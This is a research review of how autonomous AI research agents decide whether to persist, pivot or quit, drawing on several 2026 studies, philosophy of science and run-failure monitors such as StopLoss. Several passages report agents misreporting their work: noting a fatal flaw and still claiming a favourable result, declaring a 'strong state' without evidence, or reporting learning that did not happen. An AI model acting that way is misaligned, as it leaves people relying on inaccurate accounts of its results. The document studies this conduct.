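The agent working on the alarm spent just over two hours on each of its six approaches and had more than 100 hours left before its original deadline. If it had set aside 40 hours for writing and divided the rest equally, each approach would have had about 13 hours. Both agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, where a real effect is easy to miss. They also started with their most ambitious ideas, so each quick rejection left them with a weaker one. David Africa, one of the graders, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting"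 as the agent discarded them.

It is less clear that the dropped ideas would have worked. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper about the alarm, wrote that in his experience the signals the agent had tested don't work. But he objected to the agent concluding from this that no signal inside the model could do better than methods that ignore its workings. The agent may have been right to drop each approach but wrong to stop looking for others. Someone would have to test the abandoned ideas properly to count how many were wrongly dropped.

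### A weak paper revised for days

Neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first day. The second agent decided that the alarm it had been asked for couldn't exist and wrote a paper about the negative result. The paper went through ten rounds of review and revision, and each ended in a "weak reject". Both agents responded to criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They could have handed the question to a copy of the model with no record of the failed attempts, but they rarely did.

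During the extension, the agent studying personality spent nine hours testing one new method on three GPUs. When the method failed, the agent recorded the result and finished.

The reviews were a weaker signal to stop than the repeated rejections suggest. A "weak reject" sounds as if a few more fixes might be enough, and the reviews mixed fatal problems with minor ones. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its assessment too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the agents' own reviewer would have accepted a good one. Even so, after several rounds of revision hadn't changed the verdict, an agent should have expected less from the next round.

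The requirement to deliver a paper may explain both why the agents dropped their first ideas so readily and why they stuck with a weak paper. Dropping an idea is easy while others remain, but an agent that has run out of ideas and must submit something has good reason to write up what it has. Sunk costs might explain why the agents stuck with the paper, but not why they dropped their first ideas. The study suggests different causes: a lack of creativity, poor judgment, or an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

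The evidence comes from only two questions, with one main run on each, although two earlier trial runs failed in similar ways. The graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. Some of the team also had a stake in the result because they had publicly argued that runaway self-improvement by AI isn't imminent. They disclosed this and released reviews and logs so others could check their interpretation.

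### The repeat with a second model

To see whether OpenClaw was the cause, Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about the alarm to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent had the opposite budget problem, trying one hypothesis after another and testing a candidate at a larger scale only when most of its $3,000 was gone. That left a few hundred dollars for writing, and the money ran out on the third day. As with OpenClaw, the experiments were too small and the agent reported a negative finding, though it found a real dataset in which the data had shifted.

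Unlike the first harness, the new one restarted the agent with a fresh review whenever it stopped early, so the repeat can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have used its whole budget if left alone. It does show that using more of the budget doesn't by itself prevent the other mistakes. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research.

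### Tasks on which an agent should never give up

*AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 36 automatically scored tasks. Each task gives the agent a working program that performs poorly and between 2 and 12 hours to improve it. The score, from 0 to 1, depends on how the result compares with a human expert's solution, which the agent never sees.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.68, compared with 0.50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model's persistence, meaning how consistently it kept measuring the result and editing the program, predicted its final score better than the quality of its first attempt did. On one task, Claude Opus 4.6 made 44 rounds of changes in roughly 40 minutes and cut a program's running time from about 750 milliseconds to 18, compared with 100 for the expert's version. Grok 4.20 ran the test script once and quit.

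Many models misjudged their time, in one of two ways:

- GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often submitted after very little exploration, and averaged 0.36 and 0.35.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus often used all their time without submitting anything. On the GPU programming tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro took fewer than ten actions in 9 of its 12 runs because it spent so long reasoning between them.

The logs also contain a clear case of an agent abandoning work it should have kept. Qwen 3.6 Plus found a faster program than the one it submitted, but discarded the faster one because it wrongly believed that program broke the rules.

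These results seem to favour persistence, but every task has a known better solution, and the scoring doesn't penalise agents for the time or money they use. An agent that hasn't yet matched the expert may be right to change its approach, but never to give up the task. An agent that never quit would look ideal on these tasks, but in the running example it would work forever on an idea that can't succeed.

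Persistence may also depend partly on ability, since a stronger model has more reason to continue if its changes keep working. Xu and colleagues' comparison of harnesses gives some evidence on this. They rewrote one harness's instructions to tell agents not to submit their first working version, and ran four models on 25 of the tasks. Compared with the standard harness, MiMo-V2.5 gained 0.20 and DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 0.13, but GPT-5.4, the model known for quitting early, lost 0.03. GPT-5.4 may have been quitting early because it had no better ideas, though the harnesses differed in other ways too.

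### Strong starters and steady improvers

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models on the same 36 tasks in June and July 2026, with Claude Code as the harness. It recorded how much of each model's best score its first scored version had already reached, and how much of the remaining gap to a perfect score the model closed afterwards.

| Model | Scored versions per run | Share of best score reached at once | Share of remaining distance covered later | Average final score |
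|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.6 | 53% | 53% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.1 | 45% | 47% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5 | 84% | 17% | 0.65 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished with almost the same score, although Gemini produced only a quarter as many scored versions. A good start can therefore make up for a lack of persistence, at least on tasks that last a few hours. Gemini might have scored higher if it had continued, but its small later gains suggest that it was less able to improve its own work.

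The same study tested whether an agent's history helps it or keeps it stuck. Near the middle of each run, Li and colleagues made a copy of the agent that had the same program but no memory, notes or code comments. They then compared the next version of the program that each agent produced. Six of the seven models did better with their history, by 0.04 points for Claude Opus 4.7 up to 0.15 for LongCat-2.0, from the Chinese company Meituan. From the history, they could see which approaches had already failed and which settings worked.

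In fewer cases, the history did harm, because it preserved a wrong conclusion or kept the agent refining a design that had little room for improvement. Wiping an agent's memory whenever it struggles would therefore probably hurt more often than it helped. But the experiment measured only the next version, and a new approach may need several versions to outperform the old one.

Lessons from other tasks can also keep an agent on a failing approach. Claude Opus 4.7 had learned on one task that storing results for reuse saved time. It then spent six rounds trying the same approach on a program that compares pairs of words. Almost every pair was new, so there was little to reuse, and storing results only slowed the program down.

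### Misreading a silent experiment

Agents sometimes continue or stop because they are wrong about what is happening in their own experiments. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe two agents that faced almost the same evidence and made opposite decisions.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 kept waiting for a training job that had crashed. The log file stopped growing at 12:57. Between 20:46 and 22:13, the agent checked the file at least six times and noted that its size and timestamp hadn't changed, but decided that the computer was probably buffering the output. In another run, GPT-5 started three training jobs at once, found their logs empty, assumed the jobs had failed, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. That run scored zero.

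Neither agent checked for evidence, such as newly saved results, that could show whether the job was slow or dead. The first agent relied on signs such as rising memory use, which don't show that training is making progress.

The agents could also be confident without supporting results. One GPT-5 agent wrote that its system was in a "strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. It made such claims after changing code or launching a job, before seeing the effect. When results were poor, agents tended to blame the settings or the length of training instead of the approach.

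The agents' progress usually levelled off after about nine hours. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the results didn't improve. The agents spent much of the extra time on retries.

Starting again might not have helped either, because new runs kept arriving at the same idea. On a task about teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones, the team examined more than 20 runs. Every one combined small add-on layers with a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier learning, though the methods had different names.

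A run can fail even when the idea behind it is good. In some runs, the team told the agent the main idea of the published method. On one task, the agent's plan described the method correctly, but the part of its program meant to generate training data never produced any. The agent scored 71, while the published method scored 4,101. An agent that judged the idea by that score would have dropped a method that works.

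Most of these runs used GPT-5, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. Not every run had these problems. In the one run that beat the published method, the agent kept track of its results, made targeted changes and recovered from errors without repeating work.

### Finding the flaw and reporting the result anyway

Recognising a failure is useful only if the agent acts on it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, published in August 2026, examined 800 runs on 100 tasks from seven scientific fields. The runs used eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A separate AI judge read each run's files and labelled its failures from a list of 45 types.

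In the most common failure, which appeared in 82.5% of runs, the agent found a serious flaw while reviewing its own work, wrote it down, and then delivered the conclusion without fixing it. One agent compared a simple method for forecasting a building's energy use with a neural network. The network had barely learned anything, and the agent called the comparison "uninterpretable" in its own review. It could have retrained the network or added a simple baseline with a one-line change. It did neither, and opened the abstract by saying that the simple method had beaten the network by 22%.

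Three labels concern changing the plan: endlessly adjusting minor settings, giving up at the first difficulty, and persisting on a dead-end path. Together they make up only about 3% of the failures the judge recorded. This low share doesn't show that agents are good at knowing when to stop, because an agent that never considers an alternative leaves little in its files for a judge to notice. The study treats these labels as less reliable than most, and it can't rule out that tight budgets caused some of the early exits.

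One run shows how hard such cases are to judge. The agent's score was its average result on six problems, measured against a published reference. One result, −12.1, lowered the average sharply, while the others were between −2.4 and 0.9. The agent identified that problem as the most important and made one more attempt. When that failed, it decided that the data were too limited and spent the rest of its budget on a problem where it was already ahead, raising that result from 0.38 to 0.79. Raising the result on the hard problem from −12.1 to −11.7 would have improved the average about as much.

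The study counts this as a mistake. Moving on was sensible if the agent was right about the data, but the agent lacked good evidence for that belief, since it had already improved the same result twice, from −56.5 to −15.7 and then to −12.1.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), an earlier and much larger study, found a similar gap between evidence and action. It covers more than 25,000 runs. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records analysed and revised a belief after evidence had refuted it in 26%. Some runs may not have produced contrary evidence, so the second figure doesn't mean that agents dismissed it in all the other records. The study also marks where an agent has settled on an answer that the evidence doesn't fully support and refuses to revise it.

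Asking an agent to plan doesn't seem to be enough to make it update its beliefs. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that worked from a plan went from hypotheses to tests to evidence, then straight to more hypotheses or tests. It never stated how strongly it believed a hypothesis or whether the results changed that belief. The evidence might still have influenced it, but nobody reading the log could tell why it had kept one idea and dropped another.

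Some agents have the opposite weakness and give in to every objection. *Agon* (2026), a report on an automated research system, describes a component that accepted all of a reviewer's criticisms without checking them. Because the reviewer was cautious, the project drifted towards safer and duller ideas. The system also mistook weak evidence for success. It treated a quick trial of five attempts as a finished result, and it reported that a robot-style agent was learning because its training error had fallen, even though the agent still failed every time.

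### Runs in which a change of direction paid off

Agents sometimes abandon an approach and then succeed. In the forecasting run by Wang and colleagues described earlier, the agent gave up on three families of designs and found its improvement with a fourth idea. Li and colleagues report a task that asks for a faster program to match users' requests with software tools. The agent had been refining a Python version, then switched to C, a language that usually runs much faster, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68.

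In both cases the harness had prompted the agent to reconsider. Wang and colleagues' system includes a review after every round. Li and colleagues' harness prompted the agent after every five saved versions to check whether progress had stalled and, if so, to try a larger change. The switch to C may also have stretched the rules, because Xu and colleagues describe the task as one to be solved using only Python and its standard library.

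*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) also links success with late changes of direction. It analysed 119 runs on 12 tasks and compared the best and worst runs on each task. On nine of ten tasks, the best run tried more new ideas in its later stages than the worst run did. The new ideas may have caused the better results, or runs that were going well may have had more time and working code to try them with. The same analysis found that only 16% to 29% of the improvements agents claimed were real, so an agent deciding whether to switch may first need to check whether its current approach has improved anything.

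## How can an agent tell a wrong idea from a bad test of it?

An experiment tests an idea together with the code, data, measure and settings, so any of them could be at fault if the result is poor. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine, who argued that evidence never bears on one hypothesis in isolation. Whether an agent abandons the idea or redesigns the test and tries again depends on which one it blames.

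### What can fail besides the idea

| Where the fault lies | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program runs out of memory | Repair it and run it again |
| Measure | The error score divides by the wrong number | Correct the score |
| Protocol | There are too few runs to detect the effect | Redesign the experiment |
| Hypothesis | The effect doesn't exist | Drop the idea |

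Agents sometimes mistake a fault in the test for a fault in the idea. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti et al., 2026) describes an agent that ran out of memory and concluded that its method didn't scale. The cause was one large matrix that the program didn't need to store. Once the agent replaced it, the method ran and improved significantly on the baseline.

Zimmer and colleagues now instruct their agents to treat a crash as a bug, to change one thing per experiment, and to use small trial runs only to catch bugs, never to judge an idea. These rules come from the team's experience, and nobody has measured their effect. The rule about crashes sets no limit on repairs, so it could keep an agent working on a hopeless idea.

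Occasionally an agent can show that the idea itself is wrong. In another of the team's projects, an agent examined a method for pruning language models (removing some of their weights) that gave erratic results. The agent found an unfixable flaw in the method's mathematics, then developed a different technique. A mathematical argument doesn't depend on code or data, but few ideas in machine learning can be disproved this way.

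### How much a null result counts

A null result is a test that finds no effect. How much it counts against an idea depends on the test's power, the probability that the test detects the effect if the effect is real. It also depends on the false-positive rate, the probability that the test reports an effect that isn't there. If p is the probability that the idea is right before the test, then

p after a null result = p(1 − power) / [p(1 − power) + (1 − p)(1 − false-positive rate)]

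Suppose the idea starts with an even chance of being right and the test's false-positive rate is 5%. A null result from a test with 30% power lowers that chance only to 42%, because the test would probably have found nothing even if the idea were right. With 90% power, a null result lowers it to 10%. An agent that stops below 20%, as in the running example, should drop the idea after one null result from the stronger test, but only after five independent null results from the weaker one.

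In machine learning, statistical power depends largely on how many times the agent repeats each run with a different random seed. Suppose a new method cuts the error by one standard deviation between seeds, and the agent knows that standard deviation.

| Runs of each method | Power | Chance that the idea is right after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 47% |
| 3 | 34% | 41% |
| 10 | 72% | 23% |
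| 17 | 90% | 10% |

An agent should not drop a line of inquiry because of a test that would probably have missed a real effect. It can estimate a test's power, the chance of detecting an effect, before running it, but it must first choose an effect size, since every test has low power against a small enough effect. A sensible choice is the smallest improvement worth having. If the test has high power against an improvement of that size, a null result is evidence against a useful effect, though a smaller one may exist.

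A possible bug weakens the evidence further. Suppose the test has 90% power, but there is a one in three chance that a bug in the code hides any real effect. After a null result, the idea has a 29% chance of being right instead of 10%, and the chance of a bug rises from 33% to 48%. The null result makes both a wrong idea and a bug more likely, and running the same code again can't distinguish between them.

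An agent can tell the two apart with a positive control, which means running the code on a case where it knows there is an effect, such as data in which it has planted one. If the code finds the effect, that rules out the bug, and the idea's chance of being right falls to 10%. If the code misses it, the null result was no evidence against the idea, and the chance returns to 50%. This quick check could show whether to abandon the idea or repair the test.

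### How good agents' tests are

Weak tests are common. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that agents often report the result of a single seed as if it were representative, with no estimate of the variation. Some systems check whether a hypothesis is testable, but they tend to check whether its wording is specific and names something measurable. They don't check whether the planned comparison could settle it. The agents in the shadow evaluations also dropped ideas after weak tests.

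Agents also rarely test an idea in more than one way. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* found several independent tests of the same hypothesis in only 7% of the records it analysed. This matters because two different tests are unlikely to share the same bug.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) assessed the quality of a test separately from its result. Six models read recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments, each with a threshold that the result had to pass. Another agent carried out each experiment. Three models then judged whether the experiment was valid and followed the plan, and later reviewed what the evidence showed about the hypothesis.

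Missing the threshold was a poor guide to whether the hypothesis was wrong. Only half of the sound experiments that missed it gave informative evidence, though that evidence mostly counted against the hypothesis. In one case, four agents tested whether a model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed. The reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis, so missing the threshold would have been a bad reason to drop it.

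Models also differed in how well they designed decisive tests. Sound experiments proposed by GPT-6.1 Sol gave informative evidence 74% of the time, compared with 38% for those proposed by the smaller GPT-6 Luna. The judges found 18% of experiments unsound when Claude Opus 5.5 was the programmer, and 3% when GPT-6.1 Sol was.

Models can catch some bad tests. When Kanke had another model plant one defect in each of ten finished experiments, a majority of the model judges flagged eight of the altered experiments and none of the originals. The trial was small, and models also made all the other judgments in the study, without a human check.

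An agent can also run a good test and misread the result. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) reports that an agent given data without the real relationship sometimes took a high p-value as strong evidence of an effect, when only a low one would be. The agent also tried several statistical models and relied on the most favourable one. An agent that makes these mistakes will keep ideas it should drop.

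### Diagnosing a failure before acting on it

Most agents respond to a failed experiment by writing a single reflection on what went wrong. Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, argue that this ties the agent to the first explanation it thinks of, usually one that is easy to fix. Their system, SAGE, considers several explanations and works in five steps:

1. If a run produced no measurements, the system repairs the code and tries again.
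2. Otherwise it collects the scores, a summary of the code and logs, and signs of stalling, such as how far the gains have shrunk since the first one.
3. A language model proposes three to five explanations, each of which must cite evidence and blame either the method or the experimental design. If they all blame the same one, the model has to try again.
4. A separate call to the model, with instructions to be sceptical, corrects the labels and scores the severity of each explanation from 0 to 1.
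5. A fixed table converts the most severe explanation into an action.

| Severity | If the method is at fault | If the design is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Accept the result | Accept the result |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Make a local fix | Make a local fix |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Keep the hypothesis and revise the method | Revise the baselines or measures |
| 0.8 or above | Drop the hypothesis | Replace the protocol |

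On a forecasting topic, the system first repaired a program that had run no experiment. The new run gave error scores of 23 and 49, where a simple forecast would score about 1. The system judged these scores implausible and traced them to a wrong denominator in the score calculation. An agent that had accepted them might have rejected forecasting methods that worked.

Ma and colleagues compared SAGE with a version of the same harness that used ordinary reflection, on 12 topics in five fields. SAGE produced at least one relevant measurement on 11 topics, and the other version did so on 5. Two of the other version's failures came from software faults unrelated to reflection. Without those two topics, SAGE still succeeded on 9 of 10 and the other version on 5. Three researchers with doctorates in machine learning scored the papers on six topics without knowing which system had written them.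 SAGE's papers averaged 5.67 out of 10 and the other version's averaged 3.00.

Most of the failures that SAGE repaired were programs that didn't run or measured nothing, so the results mainly show better code repair. Considering several explanations for a failure does seem to help. An AI judge scored the full system's papers from 5 to 8, and from 3 to 7 when the system could consider only one explanation. But these are ranges over 12 papers, and Ma and colleagues didn't measure how often the diagnoses were correct. On a biology topic, the system redesigned the experiment three times without removing the underlying defect.

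The system's rule for dropping a hypothesis is also doubtful. Before the system drops one, it calls the model again to judge whether the run produced valid data. If the model is at least 60% confident that it did, the system keeps the hypothesis and revises the method. Ma and colleagues wanted to avoid discarding genuine negative findings, which are worth reporting. But the rule is backwards for deciding when to quit, because a run without usable data gives no reason to drop an idea, while a valid null result from a powerful test is the best reason to drop it.

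This rule overturned 11 decisions to drop a hypothesis. The system still dropped hypotheses on two topics. On both, it first did so after a "phantom run", in one case with no usable data. By the calculation above, those runs should have left the odds unchanged.

SAGE doesn't decide when to end a project either. It can drop a hypothesis or replace a protocol at most twice, and then it writes up its best result or, if it has no measurements, writes nothing. On one statistics topic it reached its limit and wrote nothing, while the version with ordinary reflection produced a paper with unsupported claims. Writing nothing was more honest, but a fixed limit ended the work. Ma and colleagues leave to future research how an agent could judge for itself when to stop.

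### Keeping a register of hypotheses

A second approach has the agent record every hypothesis, the evidence for and against it, and how strongly the agent believes it. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* proposes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, in which the agent gives each hypothesis a starting probability and states a new probability whenever it adds evidence. Results from computations can change the probability only if the agent certifies that the test was adequate. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported at 80% or above and refuted at 20% or below. It can also mark one as dormant, with a reason.

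In a project on crystal structures, the agent gave a textbook explanation a 50% chance of being right and lowered it to 14% after testing. It then proposed a refined version, which it first put at 58% and later lowered to 18%. After both were refuted, it turned to a different electronic effect, which became part of its final answer. The register shows why the agent abandoned the first two explanations.

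But the probabilities are the agent's own opinions. After a negative result from a test with 30% power, an agent could lower an idea from 50% to 15%, when the correct figure is 42%, and the register would accept the change as long as the agent had certified the test. Every hypothesis that started above 70% ended as supported, either because the agent judged them well or because it tested them too gently. The study compared three runs with the register and three without it, and it examined the steps the agents took, not whether their conclusions were right. It therefore shows that the agents kept better records with the register, but can't show whether they made better decisions.

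EpiCompass comes closer to showing better decisions. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which agents had to discover the hidden laws of simulated worlds. The agent writes each hypothesis as a formula that a computer can run. After every experiment, the system checks every formula against all results so far and labels each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral. The agent then updates its beliefs, and its next hypothesis is the best of four candidates. It must review the full record once before it submits an answer.

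On a test with altered laws of physics, agents using Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite found the right law 60.9% of the time with EpiCompass, 57.7% with EpiCompass without its belief updates, and 46.6% with a simple loop of reasoning and action. In 15.7% of runs with the simple loop, the agent recognised that evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but failed to revise it, compared with 9.5% of runs with EpiCompass.

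EpiCompass made agents better at giving up a wrong hypothesis. But the setting was easier than real research, because the simulator carries out every experiment correctly, so a result that conflicts with a hypothesis usually means the hypothesis is wrong. Yu and colleagues also couldn't test whether an agent knows when to quit altogether, because every world had a law to find and the limit on experiments was fixed.

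A register may help less if the model reasons poorly. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* attributed 41.4% of the explained variation in success to the model's reasoning ability and only 1.5% to the harness. But it compared two common harnesses, neither with a register, and used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Lakatos, Feyerabend and the missing deadline

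Scientists have faced the same problem over decades. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought it could be rational to persist with a theory that evidence seemed to have refuted, because every theory faces contrary evidence from the start. He therefore judged whole research programmes, each a series of theories built around a central idea. A programme progresses if changes to its theories predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and it degenerates if the changes only patch the theories after each failure.

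Lakatos's account of radioactive decay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970) shows how an excuse differs from a testable explanation. In 1914 James Chadwick found that electrons leave decaying nuclei with a continuous range of energies, and some energy seemed to be missing. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up the conservation of energy in such processes. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle, the neutrino, carried the energy away. His proposal also predicted a sharp upper limit on the electrons' energies, which experiments soon supported, so it was more than an excuse for the missing energy.

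Enrico Fermi then built a theory of the decay on Pauli's idea, and the available data contradicted it. Many of those data came from one substance, radium E, which was convenient to measure. Physicists learned much later that radium E is a special case. An agent that tests an idea on a single convenient dataset also risks being misled by a special case.

Paul Feyerabend objected, in an essay in the same volume, that Lakatos's standard has no practical force without a time limit. A programme that looks degenerate may be about to recover, so if it is reasonable to wait, it is always reasonable to wait a little longer. Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* notes, and he never set a limit. He answered that scientists may keep working on such a programme as long as they are honest about the risk and admit its poor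 record, but that journals and funders may refuse to support them.

Feyerabend was right that Lakatos's standard doesn't tell an agent when to abandon an idea. The stopping threshold can set that deadline, and the standard can still provide evidence about the idea's chance of success. An agent's explanation for a failure should count as progress only if it leads to a prediction. For example, if the agent blames a failure on too little data, it should predict before the next run that the method's advantage will grow with more data. If the prediction fails, the agent should drop that explanation and lower its estimate of the idea's chance of success.

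Lakatos also described a less obvious form of degeneration, in which researchers end up solving only problems they created while working on the original one. An agent can look for this by comparing its current task with the question it started from.

His permission to persist applies less well to research agents, because they spend someone else's budget. The agent's job is to report honestly how many times it has patched the idea and which predictions failed, along with the rest of the record, so that whoever controls the budget can decide whether to continue. If the agent also saves its code and results, a later agent can revive the idea when a better test becomes available.

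## Can a run that will fail be recognised early?

A monitor can catch most failing runs and still save very little, because mistakenly stopping one run that would have succeeded cancels the savings from many correct stops. Suppose an agent takes on 100 projects that each need 20 units to run in full. Thirty of them would succeed and return 100 units each. Halfway through each project, a monitor can stop it and save the remaining 10 units.

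| Policy | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Imperfect monitor | 60 | 6 | 1,060 |
| Perfect monitor | 70 | 0 | 1,700 |

The imperfect monitor catches 60 of the 70 failures but adds only 60 units, while a perfect one would add 700. Stopping a project that would have failed saves 10 units, but stopping one that would have succeeded loses 90 (the prize of 100 less the 10 saved). To be worth using, the monitor must therefore stop more than nine failures for every success. This one stops ten for every success, and it would lose money if its checks cost more than 0.6 units per project.

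Waiting for clearer evidence reduces what a correct stop can save. If the monitor could act only when a project was four-fifths complete, stopping a project that would fail would save 4 units, while stopping one that would succeed would lose 96. The monitor would therefore need to stop 24 failures for every success to break even. Its value also depends on how many projects would fail. If 70 of the 100 projects would succeed, a monitor with the same error rates would cut the net return from 5,000 to about 4,000.

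### How StopLoss decides

Liang and colleagues designed StopLoss to save more compute than it uses. They cut complete runs on 4,867 programming tasks into about 61,000 excerpts, each containing the step number and the agent's last three actions with their results. They labelled each excerpt by how its run ended, so an excerpt from a failed run became an example of when to stop, even if nothing had visibly gone wrong yet. Then they trained five copies of a small language model to predict the labels.

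During a new run, the five copies read the latest excerpt at step 5 and every three steps after that. StopLoss ends the run if their average score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold for GPT models, Liang and colleagues found the highest average score that each of 90 successful runs reached at any check, since a single high average is enough to end a run. They chose a threshold that would have stopped at most 5% of these runs.

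They also charged the monitor for its own checks. Stopping runs lowers the cost per solved task only if

g > m + r

where g is the share of running costs that stopping avoids, m is the cost of monitoring as a share of the original running costs, and r is the share of successes lost.

The table gives results on two sets of real software problems, SWE-bench Verified and the more expensive SWE-bench Pro. Hidden tests check whether each fix works. Liang and colleagues also had large general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5, judge the same excerpts in place of StopLoss.

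| Tasks | Agent | Monitor | Successes kept | Failures stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | 99.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | 100% | 0% | +0.2% |
| Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 32.3% | +34.7% |
| Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | 72.2% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | 91.6% | 19.8% | −30.6% |
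| Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | 95.3% | 31.1% | −26.5% |

In the first row, StopLoss stopped only six failing runs, but this avoided about 7% of the running costs. Monitoring added 1.5%, and the lost successes were 1% of the total. The saving would disappear if monitoring cost about four times as much.

On Verified, Claude Opus 5 was much better than StopLoss at telling which runs would fail, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.56 on the same runs. But its checks cost 45% as much as the runs and avoided only 16% of the cost of the runs. On Pro, where the agent's runs cost more, using Claude Opus 5 saved money.

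On Pro, StopLoss stopped far more successful runs than its threshold was meant to allow. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it stopped 28% of them instead of 5%, ending 40 successful runs and only 30 failing ones. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs give the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how such errors add up. Two checks that each let 98% of successful runs continue will together let 98% continue if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones.

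Cost per solved task may also make these results look better than they are. The imperfect monitor in the opening example lowers the cost per success from 67 units to 56, a saving of 16%. If each success were worth 200 units instead of 100, the saving would still be 16%, but the monitor would reduce the net return by 540 units. The 24% saving on Pro is therefore worthwhile only if the user can spend the money saved on other tasks as valuable as the 40 lost successes.

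Two runs show why the monitor makes mistakes. In one, the agent was repeatedly trying to recover a stuck terminal at step 20. StopLoss gave the run a failure score of 0.955, above the threshold of 0.876, but the finished run passed. In the other, the agent reported that its own tests had passed and it was ready to finish. The score never exceeded 0.55, but the run failed the hidden tests.

### Hard tasks and bad runs

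Liang and colleagues' agents each attempted a task once, so their results can't show whether StopLoss recognises failing runs or just hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) separated the two using repeated attempts at the same task.

In one example, an agent tried two tasks from Django, a widely used web framework, ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores what happens during a run and scores it only by its task's failure rate gets an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs. Within either task, however, its AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance, because it gives every attempt the same score.

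Benchmarks with hundreds of tasks exaggerate this effect because almost every comparison between a failed run and a successful one pairs runs on different tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that such comparisons made up more than 99.9% of the total. The table shows AUROC on about 80,000 runs by three older Llama models.

| What the predictor uses | All runs together | Attempts at the same task |
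|---|---|---|
| The task's failure rate in other attempts | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| The first 2 turns of the run | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| The first 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| The first 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Predictions within a task improve as the run goes on, but this seems to depend on the model. On 67,000 runs by a stronger coding model, the prediction score stayed at about 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth. In another dataset covering 17 models, failures were generally harder to predict for more capable models, and the predictor did no better than chance for the two strongest. More capable agents may make fewer of the obvious mistakes that a monitor can spot.

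Other studies have found much the same. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, examined 147,002 coding runs. After 20,000 tokens, their predictors did no better than chance at telling which runs of the same task would succeed. By then, 88% of the runs in their main dataset had carried out tests, so the agents had done a good deal of work. In mathematics, Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, reached an AUROC of 0.87 without reading the model's reasoning, using only how often other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. Most problems had just one other attempt.

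A predictor can also learn to recognise which model produced a run. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) compared seven recent models on the same tasks. Its predictors usually ranked two runs correctly when the stronger model had succeeded and the weaker one had failed, but they did worse than chance in the reverse case, with an AUROC of about 0.42. Reading the run did not measurably improve predictions that already accounted for the task and the model.

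Ruan and colleagues report the most optimistic results, using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. In a crafting game, these predicted failure after one round with an AUROC of up to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. Stopping the runs predicted to fail saved 60% of the tokens in the best case while keeping about 90% of the successes. However, the models were small, and the tasks lasted at most 20 rounds. The AUROC was also calculated across different tasks, so it may largely reflect which items were hard to craft. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried a similar method on programming tasks, the AUROC within a task averaged about 0.51.

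### What to do after an alarm

Shi and Assunção distinguish three causes of failure, each of which calls for a different response.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Most models fail it | Stop or ask a person |
| Weak model | The model fails many tasks | Switch to a stronger model |
| Bad run | The same model succeeds in other attempts | Try again |

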